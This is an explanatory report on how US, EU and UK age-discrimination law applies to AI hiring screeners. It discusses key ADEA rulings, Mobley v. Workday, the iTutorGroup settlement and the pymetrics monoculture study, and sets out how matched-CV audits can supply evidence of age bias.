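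An employer can discriminate by age even when the person it favors is also 40 or older, so comparing people over 40 with people under 40 is not the right test for an audit. In *O'Connor v. Consolidated Coin Caterers* (1996), James O'Connor lost his job at 56 to a 40-year-old, and the lower courts dismissed his case because his replacement also belonged to the protected group. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It reasoned that Congress banned discrimination because of age and used 40 only to limit who can bring a claim, and that replacing a 56-year-old with a 40-year-old is at least as suspicious as replacing a 40-year-old with a 39-year-old.

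Whether the favoured person is substantially younger matters more. The Court didn't define "substantially younger", though it gave the replacement of a 68-year-old by a 65-year-old as an example of very thin evidence. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the ADEA, also declined to set a number of years in its *Enforcement Guidance on O'Connor v. Consolidated Coin Caterers Corp* (1996). The federal appeals court in Chicago presumes that ten years is enough.

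A test comparing CVs from applicants aged 31 and 61 easily meets this standard, as does one comparing ages 45 and 61. An auditor should run both, because a screener might treat everyone up to 55 alike and penalise anyone older. Comparing ages one year apart can help find where a penalty starts, but a one-year difference is weak legal evidence without other support. The EEOC's guidance gives examples of such support, including remarks about age or a history of acting against the oldest workers.

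### Disparate treatment and but-for causation

Applicants rarely know why an employer turned them down, so courts usually let them begin with circumstantial evidence. In hiring cases, the applicant shows that she belongs to the protected group, was qualified, and was rejected while the employer kept looking or chose someone substantially younger. The employer must then give a lawful reason for the rejection, and the applicant tries to show that it isn't the real one.

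A paired test is most useful at that last stage. Suppose an employer says its software rejected a 58-year-old because her bookkeeping experience was weak. If the same CV passes when the graduation year changes from 1990 to 2017, weak experience can't be the whole explanation.

The applicant still has to prove that age made the difference. Jack Gross, the plaintiff in the Supreme Court case *Gross v. FBL Financial Services, Inc.* (2009), was 54 when his employer moved him to a new position and gave many of his duties to a woman in her early forties whom he had supervised. The trial judge told the jury to find for Gross if age had played a part in the decision, unless the company proved that it would have done the same anyway. The jury awarded him $46,945. The Supreme Court held that this instruction was wrong, because a worker suing for disparate treatment under the ADEA has to prove that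 age was the "but-for" cause, meaning that the employer wouldn't have made the decision without it. That burden never shifts to the employer.

Workers have less to prove under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers race, sex, colour, religion and national origin. They can establish a violation by showing that one of those traits was a motivating factor, even if other factors also played a part.

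A screener might take 3 points off for an old graduation date and advance everyone who scores at least 70. An applicant who scores 68 would have scored 71 with a recent date, so she lost the interview because of her age. Another applicant scores 55 and would have scored 58. The screener marked her down for her age too, but it would have rejected her anyway, so she can't meet the standard in Gross.

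In Bostock v. Clayton County (2020), a Title VII case, the Supreme Court described the but-for test as changing one thing at a time and seeing whether the outcome changes. An event can have several but-for causes under this test, so age need not be the only cause of a hiring decision. A matched pair works in almost the same way, because it changes the applicant's apparent age and compares the outcomes.

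Even a large audit is weak evidence about any one applicant, though. In the sample of 1,000 pairs used earlier to explain McNemar's test, the screener advanced 80 older applicants and rejected 920. The younger version of the CV got through in only 39 of those 920 cases. If an older applicant knew only that this screener had rejected her, there would be about a 4% chance that the younger version of her CV would have got through. The audit shows that the software uses age cues, but she has to show that they changed her own result.

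The best way for a rejected applicant to show that her age made the difference is to rerun her own application. If the employer still has the same model version, prompt and job description, an expert can change only the dates on her CV and see whether she advances. Employers should keep those records, and her lawyers should ask for them early, since developers retire old models.

Some models give different answers to the same input, so whether the date caused a rejection is a question of probability. Suppose the model rejects an applicant's CV in 80 of 100 runs, and rejects the same CV with a later date in 30. At least 50 of the 80 rejections, or 62.5%, must then be due to the date. Civil courts require proof that a claim is more likely than not to be true, so this would be enough if the court accepted the method. If the second figure were 60 instead of 30, the audit would show only that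 at least 20 of the 80 rejections were due to the date, and she would need other evidence.

### Does software have a motive?

Disparate treatment depends on why an employer acted, and an employer that bought a screening tool may not have known that the tool responded to graduation years. Whatever the test results, the employer could argue that it did not intend to discriminate and that any harm is disparate impact.

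An applicant could reply that the employer delegated the decision to the software, and the software treated two people differently because of a date. In Johnson Controls (1991), a sex-discrimination case, the Supreme Court held that an openly discriminatory policy is disparate treatment even when the employer has no ill will. It's unclear how far courts will extend that reasoning to a pattern a model learned in training, which is different from a written policy. The applicant's position is much stronger if the employer saw an audit with a clear age gap and kept using the tool.

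### Experience and age are legally distinct

The screener in the earlier example, which subtracts 20 points for more than 15 years' experience, would be hard to challenge as disparate treatment because of the Supreme Court's decision in *Hazen Paper Co. et al. v. Biggins* (1993). Walter Biggins was 62 when his employer fired him, apparently a few weeks before he had worked long enough to earn his pension. A jury found age discrimination. The Supreme Court held that firing someone to avoid paying a pension doesn't violate the ADEA if the pension depends on years of service, and sent the case back for the lower court to weigh the other evidence.

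Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that age and years of service are "analytically distinct" (quoted in Los Angeles Times, 1993). A younger worker may have been with an employer longer than an older one. The justices were concerned with stereotypes about older people's competence, and a decision based wholly on a factor other than age doesn't involve them.

A gap in the equal-experience design is direct evidence of disparate treatment, but a gap in the age-typical design may come entirely from the older applicant's extra years of experience. An employer can lawfully consider those years unless doing so has an unjustified disparate impact.

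The Court left open an exception, under which an employer could be liable for using pension status as a proxy for age. An employer could use experience in the same way. An auditor can test for this by comparing a 36-year-old and a 58-year-old who both have 18 years of relevant experience. A screener that penalizes long experience itself should mark both down equally. If it marks down only the 58-year-old, experience isn't the reason. The employer's prompt is also worth reading, since an instruction to avoid "people near the end of their careers" would be far more damaging to the employer than any statistic.

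Graduation years are less clear. A date isn't an age, and an employer might say it only wanted recent training. An auditor can test this explanation by adding a 2024 bookkeeping course to both CVs. If the penalty for the 1990 degree stays the same, a preference for recent training is a poor explanation.

### Disparate impact and the reasonable-factor defence

A disparate-impact claim doesn't require proof of motive. For decades it was unclear whether the ADEA allowed such claims. In *Smith et al. v. City of Jackson, Mississippi, et al* (2005), the Supreme Court decided that it did, though the police officers who brought the case lost.

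The city had raised all its officers' salaries, but gave proportionately more to those with less than five years' service, who were mostly younger. Of the officers under 40, 66.2% received raises of more than 10%, compared with 45.3% of those over 40. The Court rejected the claim because the officers hadn't identified a specific test, requirement or practice within the pay plan that caused the difference. It also did so because the city had a reasonable explanation, the need to match the starting salaries of neighbouring police forces.

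The ADEA permits an otherwise prohibited practice if it relies on a "reasonable factor other than age". An employer can therefore defend a practice that disadvantages older workers more easily than one with a disparate impact on race or sex, which has to meet Title VII's stricter test of business necessity. In Title VII cases, a court also considers whether the employer could have achieved its aims in a less harmful way, which a court in an ADEA case doesn't have to do. So if an auditor finds that a different prompt selects equally good bookkeepers without the age gap, that finding might not decide an age case, though an equivalent finding about race could decide a race case.

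In Meacham v. Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory (2008), the Supreme Court made the defence somewhat harder to use by ruling that the employer has to prove that the factor it relied on was reasonable. The laboratory had laid off 31 salaried workers, 30 of whom were at least 40, after managers scored staff on performance, flexibility and critical skills and added points for years of service.

The EEOC wrote these decisions into its regulations through the EEOC's *Disparate Impact and Reasonable Factors Other Than Age* (2012). According to the text of that regulation, 29 CFR 1625.7, on FindLaw, a factor is reasonable if a prudent employer, mindful of its duties under the ADEA, would find it so. The employer also has to show that the practice was designed and administered in a way that reasonably served a legitimate purpose. The considerations a court can weigh include:

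- how closely the factor relates to the employer's stated purpose
- whether the employer defined it accurately and applied it fairly
- whether supervisors had discretion to make subjective judgements, especially about qualities that attract age stereotypes
- whether the employer assessed the effect on older workers
- how much harm the practice did, and what the employer did to reduce it

No single item is decisive, and a language-model screener raises problems with several of them. An employer that asked a model to rate "adaptability" has invited a subjective judgement about a quality that recruiters commonly think declines with age. An employer that wanted applicants with recent software skills has a sensible aim, but must still show that the model measured those skills and not something like CV length.

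An audit can help or hurt an employer's defence. Testing the tool is evidence that the employer considered its effect on older workers. But the standard in the regulation is what the employer knew or should have known, so ignoring an unfavourable audit would count against it.

### Why a paired test is only part of an impact case

The officers in Jackson lost partly because they couldn't say which part of the pay plan caused the gap. A paired test can identify a specific practice, such as the 15-year rule.

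The applicant also has to show that the practice disproportionately harms older people, which depends on who applies. Suppose two employers use the same screener, which rejects everyone with more than 15 years' experience and then advances half of the rest. Most older applicants to the first employer have long careers in bookkeeping, while most older applicants to the second are changing career.

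| Employer and age group | Applicants | Over 15 years' experience | Advanced | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First employer, under 40 | 300 | 20 | 140 | 46.7% |
| First employer, 40 and over | 100 | 70 | 15 | 15.0% |
| Second employer, under 40 | 300 | 20 | 140 | 46.7% |
| Second employer, 40 and over | 100 | 10 | 45 | 45.0% |

The impact ratio is 0.32 at the first employer and 0.96 at the second. A matched pair with 9 and 36 years of experience would give the same result at both.

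The best evidence comes from the employer's own past applications, run through the version of the tool in use at the time. Many employers don't record age, so the auditor has to estimate it from graduation dates or ask applicants. If those applications aren't available, the next best option is an invented pool that resembles the people who apply. PopResume is one such pool, but it only covers ages up to 44.

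A realistic pool can still be the wrong comparison group. In Wards Cove v. Atonio (1989), which still governs impact claims under the ADEA, the Supreme Court called for a comparison with people qualified for the jobs. A gap among all applicants may shrink once those without a required licence are excluded. An applicant pool may also leave out people who saw the advert and didn't apply, as the experiments with age-stereotyped wording suggest.

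### Can rejected applicants sue over impact?

Federal courts disagree about whether the ADEA lets a rejected applicant bring an impact claim at all. The disagreement is about two neighbouring paragraphs. One makes it unlawful to refuse to hire an individual because of age. Impact claims come from the other, which is about employees and makes it unlawful for an employer to "limit, segregate, or classify his employees" in ways that deprive "any individual" of opportunities or harm "his status as an employee".

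In *Smith*, Justice Stevens wrote in a footnote that the paragraph on refusing to hire doesn't cover disparate impact. Justice Scalia, whose vote was needed for the majority on whether impact claims exist, said the EEOC might have been wrong to include applicants. The Court didn't have to settle that question because the officers were already employees.

The full federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia ruled against applicants in Villarreal v. R.J. Reynolds (2016). Richard Villarreal was 49 when he applied for a sales job. In its guidelines, the company told CV reviewers to look for applicants two or three years out of college and to avoid those with eight to ten years in sales. A language model with a similar instruction in its prompt would apply the same criteria much faster.

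The appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin agreed in Kleber v. CareFusion (2019). Dale Kleber, a 58-year-old lawyer, had applied for the legal job mentioned earlier, which capped experience at seven years. The employer hired a 29-year-old.

The majority in these cases relied on the word "employees" and on the fact that Congress added applicants to the matching paragraph of Title VII in 1972 but never did so in the ADEA. The dissenters pointed to the words "any individual". They also found it odd that, on the majority's reading, an employee who applies for another post at the same company could challenge the seven-year cap, while an outsider who answers the same advert couldn't.

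Some district courts have sided with applicants. A federal court in San Francisco did so in 2017, in a case against the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers. The same district ruled on the question again in 2026 in Mobley v. Workday, a case against a maker of hiring software.

In the six states where appeals courts have ruled against them, outside applicants can still sue for disparate treatment. An equal-experience pair matters most there, because it supports the only federal age claim they have. An audit that finds only a 15-year rule would be of little use to these applicants unless they could show that the rule was a proxy for age.

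### Can people over 50 be a group of their own?

Courts also disagree about which older people to count in an impact case. Suppose 100 people under 40, 100 in their forties and 100 aged 50 or older apply for a job. The screener advances 20 of the youngest group, 30 of the middle group and 10 of the oldest. The selection rate for people 40 or older is 20% (40 of 200), the same as for people under 40. A comparison at age 40 therefore shows no disparity, although the screener advances people 50 or older only 40% as often as people under 50.

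In Karlo v. Pittsburgh Glass Works (2017), a case about layoffs, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware allowed workers over 50 to bring an impact claim as a subgroup. Relying on O'Connor, the court reasoned that an employer that harms people because they are over 50 has harmed them because of age, even if it treats people of 42 well. Three other appeals courts had rejected such claims. One worry is that plaintiffs could keep moving the cut-off, say from 50 to 52 to 55, until they found a statistically significant gap.

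The concern is reasonable. In Karlo, the parties disputed whether the workers' expert should have corrected for testing several subgroups. An auditor can avoid most of that argument by choosing the age bands in advance and reporting the results for every band.

### The four-fifths guideline doesn't cover age

The 0.8 warning level for impact ratios comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. Agencies generally regard a lower ratio as evidence of adverse impact. But this four-fifths guideline applies to race, sex and ethnic groups, and the Uniform Guidelines expressly do not apply to duties under the ADEA (29 CFR 1607.2).

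An auditor can still use 0.8 for age as a rule of thumb, but a higher ratio doesn't protect an employer from liability, and a lower one doesn't prove a violation. The figures from the Jackson pay case give a ratio of 0.68, and the officers lost. The ratio can also hide a large gap in rejection rates when a screener passes nearly everyone. If 98% of younger applicants and 90% of older ones advance, the ratio is 0.92, but older applicants are rejected five times as often. With 1,000 people in each group, chance couldn't plausibly explain that difference. Courts often ask whether a gap is more than two or three standard deviations from what chance would produce, and an audit should report that number too.

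The guidelines may not last much longer. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that they are unlawful and unconstitutional, and OPM, the federal government's personnel office, then removed references to them from its hiring regulations. The EEOC plans to rescind them. The National Law Review reported that the agency's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. The guidelines never covered age, so the ADEA regulation on reasonable factors is separate from this change.

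### A fictitious applicant can't sue

The ADEA lets "any person aggrieved" bring a civil action. Federal courts also require a plaintiff to have standing, which includes having suffered a concrete injury. The 58-year-old applicant in a correspondence study is fictitious, so nobody lost a job when the screener rejected her.

Courts have sometimes let real people who pose as applicants sue. In Havens Realty v. Coleman (1982), the Supreme Court allowed a black tester to sue after a landlord falsely told her that no flats were available, because the Fair Housing Act gives everyone a right to truthful information about housing. The federal appeals court in Chicago extended the idea to jobs in Kyles v. J.K. Guardian Security Services (2000), letting two black women sue under Title VII even though they had applied only to test the employer and did not want the work. The appeals court in Washington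 had been less welcoming to employment testers in 1994. None of these cases was about age, and none had an applicant who existed only on paper.

An organisation that runs audits might try to sue on its own behalf by arguing that discrimination forced it to spend money. The Supreme Court made this harder in FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine (2024), which held that an organisation can't create an injury simply by spending money to oppose something.

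These rules limit who can bring a case, but a real applicant can still use a correspondence study as evidence. Her rejection is an injury, and the audit helps to explain why she was rejected. A tester's application to an employer's live system could also prompt the EEOC to investigate, since the agency doesn't need a complaint to look into age discrimination.

### Federal enforcement since April 2025

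The EEOC has recognised disparate-impact claims under the ADEA since 1981, according to the National Law Review, but it has now largely stopped pursuing them. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directs federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) calls this a dramatic shift away from a theory the EEOC had relied on to challenge recruiting and hiring practices.

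An internal memo followed on September 15, 2025. Bloomberg Law's *EEOC to Close Workers’ Disparate Impact Job Bias Charges* (2025) reported that staff had until the end of that month to close all pending charges based only on unintentional discrimination, with limited exceptions. The agency would then send the workers letters telling them they could sue within 90 days. Paretti, in *EEOC to Close Investigations of Disparate Impact Discrimination*, thought it reasonably certain that the EEOC would file no more disparate-impact lawsuits.

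According to Seyfarth Shaw, a former Amazon delivery driver has challenged the policy in court. She had complained to the EEOC under both Title VII and the ADEA that strict delivery quotas left no time for bathroom breaks, and she sued the agency in October 2025 after it closed her case.

An executive order can't repeal the ADEA or overrule *Smith*, so workers can still bring private disparate-impact claims wherever the courts allow them. In practice, though, a worker now has to find a lawyer and pay for the statistics without help from EEOC investigators, who could have demanded the employer's applicant records. The EEOC still handles disparate-treatment charges, and an age gap that appears when only a date changes supports such a charge, so evidence from equal-experience pairs is more valuable than it was before the order.

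### Justifying age discrimination in Europe and Britain

The European Union's Employment Equality Directive (2000/78) protects workers of every age. It bans both direct discrimination, which is close to disparate treatment, and indirect discrimination, which is close to disparate impact. It explicitly covers applicants, so the argument in Villarreal and Kleber doesn't arise.

The main difference is that an employer has very few defences for treating someone worse because of race. For age, Article 6 of the directive lets member states allow direct discrimination if it serves a legitimate aim, such as employment policy or vocational training, and the means are appropriate and necessary. Its examples include maximum recruitment ages for jobs that need long training or a reasonable period of work before retirement.

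The Court of Justice of the EU decides case by case whether an age limit is justified. In 2010 it accepted a German rule that barred people over 30 from applying to be firefighters, under a separate exception for jobs with genuine physical requirements. In 2014 it rejected a Spanish limit of 30 for local police officers, whose duties were less demanding. A screener that ranks 31-year-olds above 61-year-olds for bookkeeping jobs would be hard to defend on either basis, but a paired test showing that preference wouldn't settle the matter because the employer could still try to justify it.

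Similarly, under Britain's Equality Act 2010, less favourable treatment because of age isn't direct discrimination if the employer can show that it was a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. In Seldon v Clarkson Wright and Jakes (2012), the UK Supreme Court limited this defence to public-interest aims, such as sharing jobs fairly between generations. Wanting to cut costs or beat competitors isn't enough by itself to justify direct discrimination.

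Both systems make it easier than American law does to use a paired test at the start of a case. A claimant can compare her treatment with how the employer would have treated a hypothetical younger person in a comparable situation. The matched CV is a good model of that person if the two applicants have comparable experience. Once the claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none. In Gross, the burden of proof stayed with the worker throughout.

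British law also requires less explanation from claimants in indirect discrimination cases. In Essop v Home Office (2017), older and ethnic-minority civil servants had passed a promotion test at lower rates, and nobody knew why. The UK Supreme Court held that they didn't have to explain the gap, only show that the test put their group at a disadvantage and had disadvantaged them personally. This would help claimants challenging a language-model screener, because it may be impossible to find out why the model scored applicants as it did, but they would still need results for a real or realistic group of applicants.

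Testers face a limit in Europe too. In Kratzer (2016), the Court of Justice considered a man who had applied for a trainee post only to claim compensation, and ruled that the directive doesn't protect someone who isn't really seeking the job. Where national law allows it, an equality body can bring a case without an individual victim, as the Court accepted in Feryn (2008), which concerned an employer's public statements about not hiring immigrants. An audit with fictitious applicants could give such a body useful evidence.

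## What is known about age bias in the screening tools employers use?

Very little is public. One employer settled a case over software that allegedly rejected applicants based on their birth dates. A much larger lawsuit against the software company Workday has been running since 2023 but has not produced a public measurement of how Workday's tools treat older applicants. The largest independent study of a commercial screening tool reported gaps by race and sex but didn't cover age. Outsiders can run correspondence studies on live tools, though this is harder than testing a model with their own prompts.

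### An applicant who changed her birth date

iTutorGroup hired people in the United States to teach English online to students in China. A woman over 55 applied with her real birth date, and the company's software rejected her immediately. About a day later, according to HR Dive, she applied again with a more recent birth date and otherwise identical information, and the company offered her an interview.

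She had accidentally created a matched pair, since the two applications were for the same job and differed only in birth date. The pair was cleaner than most that researchers can build for age, because the form asked for a birth date and she could change her apparent age without rewriting her work history.

A researcher would have sent many such pairs in random order. Here there was only one pair, and the older version went first, so the outcomes might have differed because the company needed more tutors the next day. The instant rejection makes that explanation less likely.

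After an applicant complained, the EEOC sued iTutorGroup in May 2022. The agency alleged that the company's software automatically rejected women 55 or older and men 60 or older, more than 200 people in all. The law firm Seyfarth points out that the complaint described only a form that asked for birth dates and a program with fixed cut-offs, though many news reports called this an AI case. If the allegation is right, a person set those age limits, and no model learned them from data.

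A fixed cut-off gives the same answer every time, so one pair that straddles it reveals the rule, while a thousand pairs on the same side of it reveal nothing. Here is what paired tests of the alleged rule would have found:

| Ages compared | Two women | Two men |
|---|---|---|
| 31 and 52 | Both pass | Both pass |
| 31 and 57 | Older rejected | Both pass |
| 31 and 61 | Older rejected | Older rejected |

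An audit that compared only 31-year-olds with 52-year-olds would have found no age bias in the software, and neither would one that compared only men aged 31 and 57. A learned model is less likely to have such a sharp age cutoff. It might lower an applicant's score for an old graduation year in some jobs and ignore the year in others, so a single pair would reveal little about how it treats older people in general.

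The two sides settled in August 2023, and a judge approved the terms the next month. The company agreed to pay $365,000 but denied the allegations. It had already stopped hiring tutors in the United States. If it starts again, it can't ask for a birth date before making a job offer, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. iTutorGroup, Inc*. The EEOC said the deal also requires extensive anti-discrimination training for anyone involved in hiring tutors.

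No court examined the software, because the parties settled before arguing about the rejections. They had planned to argue first about whether the tutors were employees or independent contractors.

### Mobley v. Workday

Employers use Workday's software to collect and process job applications. The plaintiffs, citing a Workday witness, say that people submitted more than 356 million applications through it in 2024 and that employers made more than 27 million offers. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) summarises the Reuters story that reported these figures.

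Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and that every employer rejected him. He filed a charge with the EEOC in June 2021, and the agency dismissed it in November 2022, as Mealey's reported in *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (2025). He sued in February 2023, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability.

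The case is unusual because Workday wasn't the employer. Mobley's theory is that employers had handed over part of their hiring, including rejecting applicants, to Workday's software, which made the company their agent. Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco let disparate-impact claims proceed on that basis and dismissed the claim that Workday intended to discriminate. She contrasted Workday's tools with a spreadsheet, whose maker wouldn't be liable if an employer used it to sort applicants by age and interviewed only the young ones.

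In May 2025, Judge Lin allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, a single lawsuit that people in a similar position can choose to join. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) defines the group as people aged 40 or over who had applied through Workday since September 24, 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". An applicant meets that last condition if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application, the result wasn't a recommendation, and either the employer received the result or Workday rejected the applicant automatically. The legal standard at this stage is low, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes, and the judge made no finding that the tools discriminate.

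Workday had argued that it doesn't recommend anyone, so the group had no members. The judge pointed to Candidate Skills Match, which uses AI to extract skills from the job posting and the application, then rates the match as strong, good, fair or low. An applicant rated "low" could count as having been denied a recommendation. She left open whether a "good" rating could too. An auditor of this feature would also have to decide whether "good" counts as a rejection, because if changing a graduation year moves a CV from "strong" to "good", the pair is discordant only if it does.

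In July 2025, a judge refused to let Workday exclude people screened by HiredScore from Mobley's age bias case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Denies Workday's Bid to Narrow AI-Powered Age Bias Claims* (2025). Workday had sought to exclude them because it bought HiredScore after Mobley sued.

Judge Lin ruled on March 6, 2026, that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the ADEA, a question on which federal courts disagree. Workday had argued that the law doesn't cover applicants because Congress tried and failed to amend it to include them. According to HR Dive, the judge replied that the Supreme Court had rejected similar arguments. MLex's *Workday partly loses bid to dismiss US discrimination claims* (2026) reported that she dismissed some other claims, including those under California's anti-discrimination law. The plaintiffs' lawyers, Wiggins Childs and Winston Cooks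 (2026), had advertised a March 7 deadline for joining the age collective.

On June 22, 2026, the judge let the plaintiffs' rewritten California claims proceed. The plaintiffs now alleged that Workday designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that under California law Workday can be liable for its own conduct, whether or not the employer is. The California claims include age, so some of the age case could survive even if a higher court decided that the ADEA does not let applicants bring disparate-impact claims.

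Workday asked to appeal the ADEA question immediately. Law360 reports that Judge Lin refused on July 6, 2026, because a mid-case appeal wouldn't move the case forward.

In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to represent much larger groups, covering race, sex, age and disability. On November 10 Workday opposed that request and asked the judge to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. If she agrees, each of them would have to pursue the claim alone. She will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

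### What the two sides argue

The plaintiffs argue that Workday's AI learns from employers' existing workforces which applicants are desirable, and so reproduces whatever biases shaped those workforces. Workday disputes this. The plaintiffs also say that some rejections arrived within hours, which suggests that no person had read the applications.

Workday argues that its customers make the decisions. It told Fortune (2025) that its tools compare an applicant's qualifications with those the employer asked for, and that they aren't trained to use or identify race, age or disability. In the November filings, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), it adds that two companies built the three features at issue, trained them on different data, and left each customer to switch them on. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming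 majority of the 15,000.

A hundred rejections in a row is weaker evidence of age bias than it may seem. If each application independently has a 3% chance of success, about one in twenty people who apply for 100 jobs will be rejected every time. Among millions of applicants, this will happen to many people of all ages. An applicant's record would be more informative if compared with those of similar applicants under 40.

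One of Workday's arguments has a similar weakness. Workday says the plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and at nearly 500 that hadn't. But people mostly join such a suit because employers turned them down, so rejections would dominate both groups even if the feature lowered applicants' chances. A fair comparison needs the success rates of all applicants at both kinds of employer.

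### The missing ages

Workday's most damaging argument against the age claim is that the records the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages, so their expert didn't analyse age. Workday also says the expert declined to give an opinion on causation. An impact claim depends on showing that the tools disadvantage people over 40, and it's hard to see how anyone can show that without knowing who is over 40.

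Graduation years could fill part of the gap. In her 2025 order, Judge Lin inferred that they would often be available as a stand-in for age, and cited an earlier age case against Google in which a court had used them to identify people to notify. But Workday has pointed out that Mobley and other plaintiffs sometimes left signs of their age off their applications. An estimate based on graduation years would cover only applicants who listed one, and older applicants who did may differ from those who didn't.

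With fictitious applicants, the auditor chooses the ages, so no age data are missing. If an employer with Candidate Skills Match switched on gave access to a test posting, an auditor could submit pairs of applications that differ only in graduation year. A tool that rates applicants only on skills should give both the same rating, so this would directly test Workday's public statement. The auditor could then give the older applicant a work history typical of their age and see whether the rating changes. A 36-year bookkeeping history might add skills that the tool recognises, or names of old software that it can't match to the posting.

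The experiment couldn't replace the missing data, though:

- It wouldn't show whether Workday's AI scored any particular member of the collective.
- It would test today's version of the tool, while the claims go back to 2020, unless Workday has kept the older versions and will run them.
- It wouldn't show how real people over 40 fared, which depends on who applied where and with what history.
- It wouldn't show what recruiters did with the ratings.

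Identical ratings for pairs that differed only in graduation year would be good evidence against disparate treatment. But the court has already rejected the claim of intent, and identical ratings would not show whether the tool gives lower ratings to applicants with long careers.

Workday has tested its tools for bias, but the plaintiffs can't see the results. According to Law360, Judge Lin ruled on June 1, 2026, that attorney-client privilege protects the data.

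### Four million applications to pymetrics

Mobley's complaint also alleges that employers can use game-based assessments from the company pymetrics through a Workday connector. Workday says the connector only links employers to other companies' AI. Researchers have studied pymetrics independently, on a larger scale than any fictitious-applicant experiment.

Applicants assessed by pymetrics play 12 or 16 short online games, which measure traits such as risk-taking, planning and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish how at least 50 current employees in the job play from how random people in its database play. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and a score above 0.5 means "recommend". Employers are likely to reject the other applicants without a person looking at them.

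*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 4,197,168 applications that about 3.4 million people submitted to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. It counts adverse impact where a group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction for testing many jobs.

| Group | Recommended, all jobs pooled | Jobs with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications sent to those jobs |
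|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 47 of 883 | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 82 of 772 | 25.9% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 6 of 748 | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 4 of 877 | 0.8% |

A quarter of Black applicants' applications went to jobs where the model put them at a substantial disadvantage. The pooled figures look acceptable because the Black recommendation rate is 0.90 times the white rate, above the 0.8 threshold, and pymetrics' own researchers had reached a similar conclusion from pooled data. If the models at the affected jobs had recommended Black and Asian applicants as often as the most-recommended group, about 40,800 more of their applications would have gone forward.

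Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* explains the difference with an imaginary tool that favours Black applicants for warehouse jobs and disfavours them for finance jobs, so that the two effects cancel out. Cancellation probably explains less of the difference in the real data, because very few jobs had adverse impact against white applicants. Pooling seems mostly to have diluted the adverse impact in some jobs by combining them with many others where the groups did about equally well.

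The gaps appeared even though pymetrics tries to remove bias from each model before using it. A model can pass a check on test data and still produce a gap among real applicants. The number of affected jobs may be higher, because about 60% of applicants didn't state their race and the researchers left out jobs with too few who did.

The study reports nothing on age. The games might disadvantage older applicants, because processing speed tends to decline with age and a model trained on a young workforce might learn to score young people's way of playing more highly. This is a guess, and a correspondence study can't easily check it because a fictitious applicant can't play the games. An auditor would have to recruit real players of different ages, who would also differ in other ways, making it hard to isolate the effect of age.

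Bommasani and colleagues picked 1,000 real applicants at random and had pymetrics score their stored games against 495 models. The scoring worked for 939 applicants, each of whom would have been recommended by at least 52 models. If researchers also had the applicants' dates of birth, the same exercise would show whether older applicants had fewer jobs open to them.

Of the people who applied to ten jobs, 4% got no recommendation from any of them, which is more than expected by chance. In an earlier correspondence study, which sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies, the pattern of rejections was what one would expect if each company decided independently. So if a widely used tool put older people at a disadvantage, applying elsewhere might help them less than it used to.

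### How outsiders have got in

For years, outsiders had little information about screening tools beyond what vendors said about themselves. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, a 2019 review of 18 assessment vendors, relied on their websites. The pymetrics site said its assessment showed no bias against women or minority respondents. A table in the review listed phrases like "4/5 rule" and "adverse impact" beside some vendors' names, but outsiders couldn't verify such claims from the websites.

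In *An external stability audit framework* (2022), Rhea, Markey and colleagues tested two commercial tools, Humantic AI and Crystal, whose vendors claim they can infer an applicant's personality from CVs and online profiles. Crystal often gave the same CV different scores depending on whether it was submitted as a PDF or as plain text. An auditor who sent the older applicant's CV as a PDF and the younger one's as text could therefore mistake the effect of the format for age bias.

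Bommasani and colleagues got their data under a signed agreement with a vendor. The vendor had 30 days to review any paper and could ask them to remove confidential information, but it couldn't veto the findings. Such agreements are rare, and the researchers worry that publishing unfavorable findings may make other vendors less willing to share data. They suggest that legislators consider requiring vendors to give researchers access, as the European Union has done with very large online platforms.

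### Auditing a live tool without permission

An outsider without an agreement can still send fictitious applications to real employers. The difficulty is connecting the replies to the software.

The auditor first needs to know which employers use the tool. A web address or logo on the application page may show that an employer uses Workday, but not whether it has switched on the AI. Of the roughly 600 employers in the plaintiffs' declarations, only about 18% had enabled a challenged feature. If the feature lowered older applicants' callback rate by 5 percentage points and the other employers treated older and younger applicants equally, the average gap across all 600 would be only 0.9 points, and the auditor would need about thirty times as many pairs of applications to detect it. Vendors' customer lists, job adverts for recruiters who know a particular tool, and former employees can help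 narrow the search.

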